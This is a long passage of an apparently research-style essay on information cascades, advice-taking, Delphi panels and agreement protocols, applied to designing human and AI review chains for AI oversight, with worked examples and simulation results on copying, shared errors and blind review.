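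Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then used the true probabilities to reanalyse a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Participants went against their own evidence half of the time once its chance of being wrong reached 0.61, or odds of about 1.6:1. When they should have followed others, they made the better choice 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what they could have earned. When they should have trusted their own draw, they made the better choice 92% of the time and earned 93% of what they could have. Most of the mistakes cost them little. They still leaned towards their own evidence, but far less than the original study suggested.

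This stubbornness can make a chain of reviewers more accurate. If each reviewer's evidence is right 60% of the time, a reviewer whose evidence contradicts two earlier verdicts faces odds of 1.5:1 that their own evidence is wrong. That is just short of what the average participant required before giving in, so a typical reviewer would stick to their own evidence. With three earlier verdicts against them, the odds are 2.25:1 and the reviewer would give in. A cascade would therefore start when one verdict leads by three instead of two, and the error of a long chain would fall from 30.8% to 22.9%. A reviewer who holds out against a lead of two is right only 40% of the time, but their verdict reveals evidence that a rational reviewer would have hidden by following the earlier verdicts. Banerjee wanted to achieve the same effect by keeping early participants blind.

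People can make the opposite mistake when they have strong evidence but several others agree on a different answer. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018), some participants watched others guess in turn, then made a choice that nobody else would see. They had better evidence than the people they watched. When a handful of identical choices contradicted that evidence, they followed the group more often than a rational person would. As a result, they did worse than they would have without seeing the others' choices.

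That result is a problem for the advice to put the best reviewer last, which assumes that an expert at the end will use their expertise. The last reviewer is also the most likely to see a series of matching verdicts, and the experiment suggests that better-informed people may give those verdicts too much weight. Experts on the dot-counting and map tasks did not give too much weight to what they were shown, perhaps because they saw a single value instead of several people in agreement.

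### Mistrust and double counting

In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018) measured how much weight people give to each earlier person's evidence. They asked for probabilities because a verdict shows only which side a person chose. An object was worth either 0 or 100, and each student received a private signal that was right about 70% of the time. The students took turns in groups of about ten or of four. Everyone after the first saw all earlier estimates, stated a probability, received their own signal and then stated a second probability. The first probability showed what they had learned from others, and the second showed how they used their own signal.

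The 119 students in the main experiment gave signals from early and late predecessors about the same weight, roughly half the correct one. The researchers found no sign of redundancy neglect, which would have given the first student's signal the most influence because it is repeated in every later estimate. The students gave their own signals a weight statistically indistinguishable from the correct one. Another 30 students, who saw a series of signals themselves without predecessors, weighted all the signals about correctly, so poor arithmetic does not explain why the others underweighted their predecessors' signals.

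Angrisani and colleagues call this overconfidence, but mistrust might be a better word. They favour the interpretation that people read their own evidence correctly but doubt that others did the same. If six of eight predecessors had favourable signals and two had unfavourable ones, the correct estimate is 0.97. A student who gave each of these signals half its proper weight would estimate 0.84.

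Whether this does any harm depends on how much of the history reviewers see. A reviewer who sees every earlier estimate and discounts all the signals equally can still tell which side has more support. The tenth reviewer's estimate would be too cautious, but it would fall on the right side of 0.5 about 90% of the time, as often as an ideal reasoner's.

If each reviewer saw only the latest estimate and gave it half weight, the second-to-last reviewer's evidence would count half as much as the last reviewer's, the evidence from the reviewer before that a quarter as much, and so on. All the earlier evidence together would count for less than the last reviewer's, so the final estimate would always favour the same side as the last reviewer's evidence. If each reviewer's evidence were right 70% of the time, the final estimate would be wrong 30% of the time, however many people took part.

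A developer needs to find out which mistake their reviewers make before deciding whether to show them the history, because redundancy neglect is a reason to hide it and mistrust is a reason to show it. The students in this experiment saw the whole history, and they might have responded differently if they had seen only a single number.

Some people count the same evidence twice. Eyster and Rabin tested their theory in an experiment with Weizsäcker, in which each participant had a private number and had to state the sum of everyone's numbers so far. Participants could see all the earlier totals but only needed to add their own number to the latest one. About three quarters did this. The rest gave the earlier totals too much weight, which caused mild losses overall.

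The losses were much larger when four people moved at a time. Suppose the first four state their own numbers, and each of the next four adds those numbers to their own. A ninth person who adds up the second group's totals has counted the first group's numbers four times and must subtract them three times. Participants made this kind of correction in 16% of all the cases that called for it, and in 35% of those where the need was most obvious. Late totals were far too extreme, and people would have earned substantially more by ignoring their predecessors.

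A developer can create this situation without noticing. For example, four models might each read the same first assessment and write a report for a human reviewer. The reviewer would then need to work out how much of the reports' agreement comes from the shared assessment.

Mistrust and double counting can also occur together. Angrisani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker in which people seemed to count how many predecessors had chosen each option. They ignored their predecessors' influence on one another and gave each choice too little weight. The two mistakes partly offset each other in a short sequence, but in a long one the double counting could outweigh the mistrust because the number of repeated verdicts keeps growing.

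People therefore tend to defer too little when they have ordinary evidence and only a few earlier answers, and too much when many earlier answers agree, particularly if those answers share a source. A chain moves from the first situation towards the second as it gets longer.

### When copying corrects mistakes

Earlier answers can help even if they contain no new evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had people in groups of eight guess the majority colour in an urn over 20 rounds. Six of the ten balls had the majority colour, so a single draw matched it 60% of the time. Everyone saw every draw in the group, and in one version they also saw each other's earlier guesses.

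People who saw others' guesses were correct about 5% more often than those who did not. A rational person would have ignored the guesses, because the draws already contained all the evidence, and a person who neglected redundancy should have become less accurate after seeing them. Most of the benefit came when the two colours had appeared in similar numbers, so it was hard to tell which was ahead. People then chose the colour that had appeared more often 79% of the time if they saw the guesses and 73% if they did not. When the draws clearly favoured one colour, people paid little attention to the guesses.

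The participants apparently used the other guesses to check their own counting. This is a good reason to copy, as long as people make different counting mistakes.

The game also differs from a chain in that the same people guessed again in every round and could take back an early mistake. Group size may matter too. Agranov and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini with groups of two, where seeing the other person's guesses made no significant difference.

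In another version, participants saw their own draws and everyone's guesses, but not other people's draws. They did better than people who worked alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Larger groups did do better when the draws were public as well. The paper calculates that, by the last round, an ideal reasoner would be right 81% of the time working alone, 90% after seeing seven other people's guesses, and over 99% after seeing their draws. The information that guesses leave out is a reason for an oversight chain to pass on the evidence as well as the estimate.

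### Taking advice

Psychologists have studied much the same question in research on advice-taking. In a typical experiment, participants give an estimate, see someone else's and then give a final answer. The weight they give the advice is the share of the distance between the first two estimates that they move toward it. A person who first says 100, sees 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. Mayer and Heck note that these studies usually find that people give advice less weight than it deserves, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

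In Rebholz and colleagues' reanalysis of the first sequential collaboration experiments, by contrast, the shown value strongly influenced people's judgments. Its influence was about the same at every position in the chain, although it varied less from person to person towards the end. Participants did not know their position, so they had no particular reason to trust a late value more, even though late values were better.

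Rebholz and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because people can opt out. A person who keeps the shown value gives it a weight of 100%. If 60 out of 100 reviewers keep the value and the other 40 give it a weight of 30%, the average weight is 72%, even though those 40 discounted the value as heavily as people in advice experiments do. In that case, the strong influence would mostly come from people who knew little and sensibly abstained. This would fit the earlier finding that chains are more accurate when people have the option to keep a value.

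Anchoring is another possible explanation. People in advice experiments write down their own estimate before they see the other one, while people in these chains saw the shown value first and may never have formed an independent opinion to weigh against it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting everyone opt out but asking a random half to write down a private estimate before seeing the shown value. If the shown value influenced that half much less, anchoring would be the better explanation.

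### Judging before or after seeing an AI's answer

AI systems make discounting more expensive, because their answers are often better than the reviewer's own. Suppose a human's independent estimates have an error variance of 4 and an AI's have a variance of 1, and that their errors are unrelated. If the human's final answer gives the AI's estimate a weight of w, its variance is

4(1 − w)² + w².

The best weight w on the AI's answer is 0.8, which reduces the variance to 0.8. With w = 0.3, as in the advice example, the variance is 2.05, more than twice that of the AI alone. The human improves on the AI's answer only if w is between 0.6 and 1.

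Shared errors make even this modest improvement harder to achieve. If the human's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, the best weight to put on the AI's estimate in this example is 1. A human who is less accurate than the AI and has learned from the same sources may be unable to improve its estimate, however carefully they weigh it against their own.

A developer can ask people to judge before they see the AI's answer, or show them the answer from the beginning. Wang (2026) points out in *Recursive Organization Improvement* that showing the answer first can appear to help because it gives the AI's estimate more weight. In the example above, a plain average of two independent estimates has a variance of 1.25. Suppose the human instead sees the AI's estimate and moves 60% of the way towards it, and the developer then averages the result with the AI's estimate. The variance falls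 to 0.8, but the developer could have achieved the same by hiding the AI's estimate from the human and giving it a weight of 0.8 in the average.

Showing the AI's answer first helps if it gives the human information they lack, for example by pointing to a line of code they would have missed. If the human judges first, they form an independent opinion and can still learn from the AI's answer before making a final decision.

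Medical image reading can help show what to measure. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, an AI classifies 900 correctly. A doctor working alone classifies 800 correctly, and their errors are independent of the AI's. The doctor would then be right on 80 of the AI's 100 errors and wrong on 180 of its 900 correct answers. The table shows the results if the doctor has the final say and adopts the AI's answer in some share of the cases where they would have disagreed.

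| Share of disagreements in which the doctor adopts the AI's answer | AI errors caught | Correct AI answers spoiled | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 800 |
| Half | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 850 |
| All | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 |

In the second row, the doctor's accuracy rises from 80% without the AI to 85% with it, even though the doctor now catches half as many of the AI's errors and the final answers are still less accurate than the AI's own. A study that compared only the doctor's accuracy with and without the AI would miss both problems. Studies of people who review AI output therefore need to report how many AI errors people catch and how many they adopt, as well as overall accuracy.

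The table also shows that deference can be the right choice. Each additional case in which this doctor defers raises accuracy on average, because the AI is more often right. Deferring does more harm than good only if missing an AI error is more than 2.25 times as bad as overriding a correct answer. The ratio may well be higher in AI oversight, where rejecting a safe program causes a delay but approving an insecure one may let an attacker in.

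A better reviewer would defer selectively, accepting the AI's answer only when it is right. The participants in *Learning Through Imitation* did something like this by copying others mainly when their own evidence was weak. An AI draft could make it harder to defer selectively if it reads equally well whether or not its conclusion is correct.

How people respond to urns and maps may not predict how they respond to an AI's written argument. Wang cites a meta-analysis which found that combinations of humans and AI vary widely in how well they perform relative to the human or the AI alone. It is therefore risky to assume that people defer equally on every task.

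### When copying looks like shared error

If two reviewers agree on a wrong answer, one may have copied the other, or both may have made the same mistake independently. Wang studied the difference between these cases in a simulation, without real human or AI reviewers. Each simulated agent has a fixed chance of being wrong, a chance ρ of sharing one error draw with all the other agents on a task, and a chance η of copying the answer it is shown. The simulated humans make independent errors and never copy.

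In the simplest case, one agent proposes a verdict and another reviews it, and each alone is wrong 10% of the time. The probability that their public verdicts differ is

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − ρ)(1 − η).

Since ρ and η enter the formula in the same way, strong sharing alone produces the same record as strong copying alone. The two cases differ only when the reviewer cannot see the proposal.

| | Shared errors (ρ = 0.8, η = 0) | Copying (ρ = 0, η = 0.8) |
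|---|---|---|
| Verdicts differ, reviewer sees the proposal | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Both are wrong, reviewer sees the proposal | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Verdicts differ, reviewer is blind | 3.6% | 18% |
| Both are wrong, reviewer is blind | 8.2% | 1% |

A developer who had only the public verdicts could not tell whether a reviewer had copied the proposal or made the same error independently, even after learning the correct answer to every question. Hiding the proposal prevents copying but does not reduce shared errors. Reducing those requires a reviewer who makes different mistakes.

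With more agents, copying also makes the record look more reliable while the answers get worse. In one of Wang's examples, three agents review a fourth agent's proposal, ρ is 0.1, and the majority decides. Increasing η from 0 to 0.8 raises the share of unanimous verdicts from 69.1% to 91.2% and the error rate from 3.52% to 9.64%. When the proposal is wrong, the probability that all three approve it rises from 10.1% to 59.6%. If the reviewers are blind, the error rate stays at 3.52%.

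This is particularly harmful if a human steps in only when the agents disagree, because the more the agents copy, the fewer wrong answers reach the human. Having the human override a random sample of unanimous verdicts would not help in this example, because about 6.5% of those verdicts are wrong with η at 0.8, while Wang's simulated humans are wrong 20% of the time in the main comparison. The developer could still check a random sample against reliably established answers to measure how well the agents perform, without having the human override any verdicts.

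### Where the human should go

Wang also searched for the arrangement with the fewest errors under a fixed budget. In the main comparison, humans are wrong 20% of the time and agents 10%, a human judgment costs four times as much as an agent's, and agents copy an earlier answer half the time when they can see one. In the arrangements searched, a human or an agent proposes an answer, agents review it and, in some cases, a human settles disagreements.

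When the agents' errors are independent, the best arrangement has no human. One agent proposes an answer, six others judge it blind, and the majority decides. The error rate is about 0.3%, and replacing some of the agents with a more expensive and less accurate human would raise it.

When the agents always make the same errors, the error rate is 10% however many agents there are. The best arrangement in that case uses two humans and one agent, and its error rate is 7.2%. The first human proposes an answer, and the agent judges the question without seeing that answer. If they disagree, the second human decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the three, but the second human is needed only 26% of the time.

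The position of the first human matters because identical agents never disagree. If one agent proposed the answer and others reviewed it, a human who is called in only after a disagreement would never be called. Having a human start could also help in practice, because someone who has not seen the AI's answer cannot anchor on it or copy it. The simulation does not capture this benefit because its humans never copy.

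The comparison is less encouraging for a developer who can afford only one human. If all the agents share their errors and the human is wrong twice as often as they are, placing the human anywhere in the sequence does not lower the average error rate below 10%, because the agents are more likely to be right when the two disagree. A single human helps only if they know something beyond their simple verdict, such as which questions they are good at or which errors the agents tend to make. The case for correction depends on people recognising their own expertise, and this ability therefore becomes more important as the AI improves.

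These results depend on the assumed numbers and on which arrangements Wang included in the search. The search did not include humans who copy the answer they are shown, or a human who reviews an agent's proposal as one voter among several.

Learning which arrangement is best can also cost more than it gains. In a test with heavy copying, Wang simulated a developer who paid for private judgments, judgments made after seeing an answer, and correct answers to compare them with. The developer used these records to choose an arrangement, and the average error fell to 1.77%. A developer who bought the same records but assumed that nobody copied had an error of 9.82%. Using three blind agent reviewers every time gave an error of 3.52%, but it had the highest overall value of the three approaches because it required no continuing measurements. Blind review had the highest overall value in five of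 the six settings Wang compared, so it is a reasonable default when a developer cannot afford to measure copying.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Wang proposes randomly varying whether reviewers see the earlier answer before they commit to their own. The experimenters would record reviewers' initial and final judgments, establish the correct answers independently, and track how much attention reviewers give. They would separately vary who can escalate or overrule an answer, since that changes the outcome even if people's judgments stay the same.

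An experiment on human reviewers of AI output could randomly assign people to three groups. The first group would answer the questions without seeing the AI's answers. The second would write down their own answers, then see the AI's and decide whether to revise. The third would see the AI's answers immediately and could keep or change them, as in an ordinary chain. The second and third groups would see the same mixture of correct and incorrect AI answers.

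The blind group's judgments show how often people disagree with the AI when they cannot copy it. If that group disagrees on 18% of questions and people who see the answer first disagree on 3.6%, Wang's method gives a copying rate of 1 − 3.6/18, or 80%. This estimate assumes that people who change their minds are only copying. To find out whether they also learn from the AI, the experimenters would need to compare repair and spoil rates across the groups.

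Comparing the second and third groups would show whether writing down a judgment makes people less likely to copy the AI's errors. Wang's simulation assumes that writing one down has no effect on later copying, but people may be more willing to defend a judgment they have recorded. They may also defend a wrong one, so the spoil rate could rise along with the repair rate.

The experiment would need about 170 wrong AI answers per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in the repair rate from 55% to 40%. It would need more if each person reviews many of them. If the AI is right 95% of the time, getting 170 wrong answers would take about 3,500 ordinary tasks per group. The experimenters could plant errors to reduce the number of tasks, but people may find invented errors easier to spot than real ones. Old cases in which the AI's mistake was discovered later would be a better test.

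If people who see the AI's answer first catch almost as many errors as people who commit to a judgment beforehand, that would strongly support the view that reviewers correct errors in the setting that matters for AI oversight. If they catch far fewer errors and wrongly change about as many correct answers, early errors persist because people see the answer before judging, and a developer could reduce the problem by having them judge first. A second version of the experiment, in which several AI models have already endorsed the answer, would show whether people become less willing to disagree as more models agree.

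## Is agreement a sign of accuracy? Delphi panels and exchanged forecasts

Shared estimates often settle. A market price stops moving when no trader expects to profit from changing it, and a chain of verdicts stops changing once a cascade begins. In Mayer's chains of twenty people, accuracy levelled off after about ten turns, even though people kept making changes to the end. A settled estimate may still be unreliable, because reviewers can stop disagreeing when they have copied one another or made the same mistake, as well as when they have pooled what they know.

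### How rational people reach agreement

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree, even if they have since seen different evidence. If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two estimates must be equal. A rational person treats a colleague's different estimate as a sign that the colleague has seen evidence they have not, and adjusts their own estimate.

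In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two people could reach agreement. The two people take turns stating their estimates, and each updates after hearing the other, until neither has a reason to change.

Suppose a program has one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of nine modules. Two reviewers want to know the probability that it is in module 3 or 4, which handle passwords. The first reviewer has the result of a test that shows whether the flaw is in modules 1 to 3, modules 4 to 6, or modules 7 to 9. The result was modules 1 to 3. The second reviewer has the result of a different test, which shows whether the flaw is in modules 1 to 4, modules 5 to 8, or module 9. That result was modules 1 to 4. Each reviewer knows how the other's test works but not its result.

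| Turn | Reviewer | Estimate | What the other reviewer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1/3 | The flaw is not in modules 7 to 9 |
| 2 | Second | 1/2 | The flaw is in modules 1 to 4 |
| 3 | First | 1/3 | The flaw is not in module 4 |
| 4 | Second | 1/3 | Nothing new |

On the third turn, the first reviewer repeats their earlier estimate. If their test had pointed to modules 4 to 6, they would now know that the flaw was in module 4 and would say 1. The repeated estimate therefore rules out module 4, and the second reviewer moves from 1/2 to 1/3. Both reviewers now agree on 1/3, the same estimate they would have reached by sharing their test results. If each reviewer had taken only one turn, as in an ordinary chain, the estimate would have ended at 1/2.

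### Two coins

Rational people can also agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins after a toss, and both estimate the probability that the coins match. The first person sees heads. The other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so they say one half. They would have said the same after seeing tails, so the second person learns nothing from the estimate and also says one half. However many times they exchange estimates, both will keep saying one half. If either had told the other which side they saw, the other would have known whether the coins matched.

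Checking the two people's track records would not reveal the problem either. Their estimates are perfectly calibrated, because they give a match a probability of one half and, over many tosses, the coins match half the time.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) show in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that people who nearly agree are close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything, if their pieces of evidence are substitutes. Pieces of evidence are substitutes when each is worth less to someone who already has the others. Two noisy tests for the same flaw are usually substitutes. The coins are the opposite, because a coin that is worthless alone settles the question for someone who has seen the other.

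Evidence about software can work like the coins. One reviewer may know which function receives data from the internet, and another may know which function fails to check the length of its input. An attacker can get in only if these are the same function. Neither fact alone changes the probability of a break-in much, so both reviewers could leave the shared estimate unchanged, and the developer would see them agree.

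The obvious remedy is to share findings as well as estimates. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) investigates which short messages help language models combine different private information. In one arrangement, a model sends its partner the frequency with which it chose each action across repeated samples. These frequencies convey more than a single choice, but in the coin problem they would be evenly split whatever the model had seen.

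### An agreement protocol for a person and a model

People are not perfectly rational, and they may not start from the same beliefs. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumptions of perfect rationality and shared starting beliefs with a weaker one about track records. In its protocol, a model might first predict the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor, who may know things the model does not, such as how the patient reacts to touch, replies with their own probability. They take turns until their latest predictions differ by at most a chosen margin, ε. They then learn the true outcome and move on to the next case.

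Collina and colleagues call the main requirement conversation calibration. If the model is conversation-calibrated, then among all the cases in which the doctor has just said 0.6 and the model replies with 0.8, 80% of the patients have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model. Because the requirement applies only to the latest two numbers, it is much easier to meet than a requirement to use the whole conversation perfectly.

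If the two are calibrated, they eventually have to agree, because every disagreement reduces the average squared error. In the example, the doctor's estimate of 0.6 has an error of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20, and the model's estimate of 0.8 has an error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between their estimates. A reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than ε therefore lowers the error by more than ε². The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so large disagreements have to end.

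Over a large enough number of cases, the two will agree to within a margin ε in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 10%, the limit is 1,000 rounds. This is a worst case, but the guarantee alone does not ensure a short conversation. If the two only need to agree on which action to take, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, where ε now measures how much worse one action may be than another.

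The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones, and the improvement grows with the length of the conversation. If the two parties agree immediately, the guaranteed improvement is negligible. For example, the people with the coins are perfectly calibrated and agree at once, and their average squared error stays at 0.25 even though their combined knowledge would reduce it to 0.

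Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated. The algorithm compares earlier predictions with outcomes, which an overseer may never learn. The human's replies must also be calibrated, and no algorithm can ensure that. In an experiment by Angrisani and colleagues, students gave their predecessors' evidence about half the weight it deserved, so they would probably not have met this requirement.

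### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a more practical procedure, the Delphi panel, in the 1950s. Panel members answer a question separately and anonymously. An organiser shows them a summary of the answers, often the median and sometimes the reasons people gave, and they answer again. After two or more rounds, the organiser usually takes the median or mean of the final answers. Unlike reviewers in a chain, each member keeps their own estimate.

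In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer stated that their purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds, the range was 167 to 360. The highest answer had fallen from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the panel had moved closer to the truth.

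*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported experiments that could test accuracy because the questions had known numerical answers, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, the participants, who were mostly students, usually saw the group's median and the range that contained the middle half of the answers. The median became more accurate on 89 of the 220 questions, became less accurate on 51 and did not change on 80. In each of the eleven groups, the median improved at least as often as it got worse.

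People might also improve their answers just by thinking again. Dalkey tested this by asking two groups to answer a second time without feedback, one after a day and the other after half an hour.

| Change in the median from the first round to the second | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven groups with feedback | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| No feedback, one day later | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Comparison group with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
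| No feedback, half an hour later | 4 | 9 | 7 |

The groups without feedback did not improve, which suggests that feedback caused the gains elsewhere. But each of these comparisons used 20 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

Agreement rose much more than accuracy. In the first round, groups whose answers were closer together tended to be more accurate, but the correlation between spread and error was only 0.26. After people had seen each other's answers, the error was larger relative to the remaining spread, so the same degree of agreement was weaker evidence of accuracy than before. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much.

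First-round agreement was more informative when combined with participants' ratings of their own competence. On the questions where groups' average self-ratings were highest, the median was off by a factor of about 1.15 when the first answers were close together and about 2.6 when they were widely spread. But the individuals who rated themselves highest did not form a more accurate subgroup. Self-ratings seemed to reflect how difficult the question was more than who knew the answer. This is a concern for chains, which depend on each reviewer knowing when to abstain.

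Later assessments of Delphi differ widely. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), also published by RAND, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and was more favourable. Delphi groups did better than a statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

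These counts support revision after independent answers, but they do not measure the size of the improvement. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured group methods. They also caution that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original idea, so the results may not apply to panels of experts on hard questions.

### Who changes their answer

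Participants in Dalkey's experiments were more likely to change their answers, and changed them more, the further they were from the median. Those who kept their answers tended to have been more accurate in the first round than those who changed them. This explains part of the improvement, as a small example shows.

Suppose the true answer is 100. Three people say 110 and two say 200, so the average is 146. If the two who said 200 move halfway towards the average, to 173, and the others keep their answer, the new average is about 135. The average is closer to the true answer because only the less accurate people moved, even though nobody learned anything about the subject.

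In a chain, by contrast, knowledgeable people gain influence by changing the estimate, because leaving it alone preserves somebody else's number. A Delphi panel member who changes nothing preserves their own. Both procedures can give more weight to knowledgeable people without identifying them, but a developer cannot use the same measure of activity to find the experts in both.

Movement towards the median explains only part of the improvement. If everyone had moved towards the median without crossing it, it would have stayed where it was. Some people must therefore have crossed it, and they did so in the right direction more often than not. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more, although distance from the median had a much stronger effect than distance from the truth. Dalkey suggests that the feedback brought out knowledge that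 people had not used in their first answers.

When the group's first answer was already very accurate, the second was usually a little worse. This resembles the earlier calculation with repair and spoil rates, in which reviewers who improve mediocre answers can damage good ones. Dalkey thought it might be better to skip the second round on questions where the first answers seemed reliable.

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that imitated a Delphi panel and varied the number of opinions people saw before revising a forecast. People were most likely to change their forecasts in the smallest and largest groups and least likely in groups of intermediate size, but group size had no effect on how much the revisions improved the forecasts. The number of people who change their minds is therefore a poor measure of whether feedback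 has helped.

### Do reasons help more than numbers?

Dalkey found no sign that sharing reasons along with numbers made answers more accurate, even though reasons can explain why people disagree. In one experiment, participants whose second answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain them, and the group saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. A comparison group received only the numbers. The explanations did not make the answers more accurate. In another experiment that included reasons, the answers were best in the second round and got worse afterwards, but that experiment had no comparison group.

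These participants were guessing from general knowledge, and nobody brought in a document or measurement that the others lacked. Dalkey notes that the experiments tested only the effect of additional opinions, and that hard information might have a different effect. A reviewer who says "I reran the test and it failed" gives the next reviewer something to check, unlike one who says only "this seems optimistic".

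Discussing the questions in person did not help either. When two groups of five alternated between questionnaires and face-to-face discussion, the questionnaires produced the better answer on 13 of the 20 questions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results of a second experiment and an outside study also favored questionnaires. Dalkey attributes the weakness of discussion partly to talkative people, since how much people talk has little to do with what they know.

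Dalkey also proposed weakening the feedback. Instead of seeing the median, each person would see only where their answer ranked, for instance that it was higher than 90% of the others. Someone with an unusual answer might then reconsider it, but would have no number to move towards. In a chain, a developer could similarly tell a reviewer that their private estimate is well above the shared one without revealing the shared one.

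### Why social influence sometimes helps and sometimes hurts

Other experiments seem to contradict the favourable Delphi results. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues as evidence that seeing others' answers can reduce the diversity of opinions without making the group more accurate.

Estimates can converge without their average becoming more accurate. Suppose that five people estimate a quantity at 60, 80, 100, 140 and 170, and that the true value is 80. Their average is 110. If they all move halfway towards it, their estimates become 85, 95, 105, 125 and 140. The range is half as wide, but the average is still 30 too high. The new range also excludes the true value, which the original range included, so it is a worse measure of uncertainty.

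Dalkey's groups avoided this result because their more accurate members changed their estimates less. When accuracy has little to do with who changes their estimate, a group can converge without becoming more accurate. The two findings are therefore compatible, and in both, estimates converged more than their accuracy improved.

A sharper conflict concerns people who see earlier answers before giving any answer of their own. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (2020), Frey and van de Rijt had participants choose between two answers one after another, while other participants answered the same questions independently. The table shows how often the majority was right on 25 of the questions in four of the sessions.

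| Session in March 2017 | Correct majorities after seeing earlier answers | Correct majorities with independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 21 | 24 |
| 6 March | 17 | 24 |
| 7 March | 19 | 21 |
| 8 March | 21 | 22 |

Together, the majorities were right 78% of the time with social influence and 91% without it. One of the remaining sessions was a tie, and the independent groups did better in all the others.

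Individuals nevertheless became more accurate on average when they could see earlier answers. The cascade model explains how this can happen even as the majority becomes less accurate. In the earlier example, where evidence is right 70% of the time, a reviewer late in a long chain is right about 84.5% of the time. But almost everyone late in the chain gives the same verdict, so the majority is no more accurate than one late reviewer, whereas a majority of 21 independent votes would be right 97.4% of the time.

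For the same reason, a developer should not judge a chain by the accuracy of its individual reviewers. Each reviewer may become more accurate after seeing the shared estimate, even as the group loses the advantage of independent judgments.

A second experiment, run online, followed 100 people on each question. According to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, the group eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. But when the first few people got a hard question wrong, the wrong majority lasted through all 100 turns.

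A simple model shows why the difficulty of the question could make such a difference. Suppose a share s of participants use their own judgment and are right with probability q, while the others copy the current majority. When the majority is wrong, the share of new answers that are right is s × q, and the majority will eventually change if this share exceeds one half. On an easy question with s = 0.7 and q = 0.9, 63% of new answers are right. On a hard one with s = 0.4 and q = 0.6, only 24% are, so additional participants make the wrong majority larger.

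Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland similarly found in another experiment that people conformed more on harder tasks and copied more in larger groups. Large groups facing hard tasks were therefore the most likely to settle on a wrong answer by copying each other. This is worrying for AI oversight because developers are most likely to add reviewers when a question is hard.

Frey and van de Rijt attribute the conflict with earlier studies to whether people judge before or after seeing others' judgments. In the studies with favourable results, everyone voted independently and then had a chance to revise. Seeing others' votes does harm instead of good if people see them before voting independently. A Delphi panel starts with everyone's evidence because its first round is independent, whereas only the first reviewer in a chain makes an independent judgment.

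This is probably the best single explanation, but it is not enough to predict every chain's result. People in Mayer and Heck's chains improved the estimate without an independent first round. They worked with numbers and maps, which can preserve small corrections, and they could leave an estimate unchanged if they had nothing to add. In Frey and van de Rijt's experiments, everybody had to choose one of two answers, so people who knew nothing still added a vote that later participants could mistake for evidence. An independent first round therefore seems more necessary in a chain where reviewers must answer yes or no than in one where they give probabilities and can abstain.

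### Panels of language models

Language models make Delphi panels cheap to run, and several recent studies measure whether the panels' forecasts are more accurate after revision. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave groups of three models 202 yes-or-no questions about future events. Each model made an independent forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then forecast again. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one of these models. The models in a group received either the same background information or different parts of it.

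The researchers scored the median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Lower values are better.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
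| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

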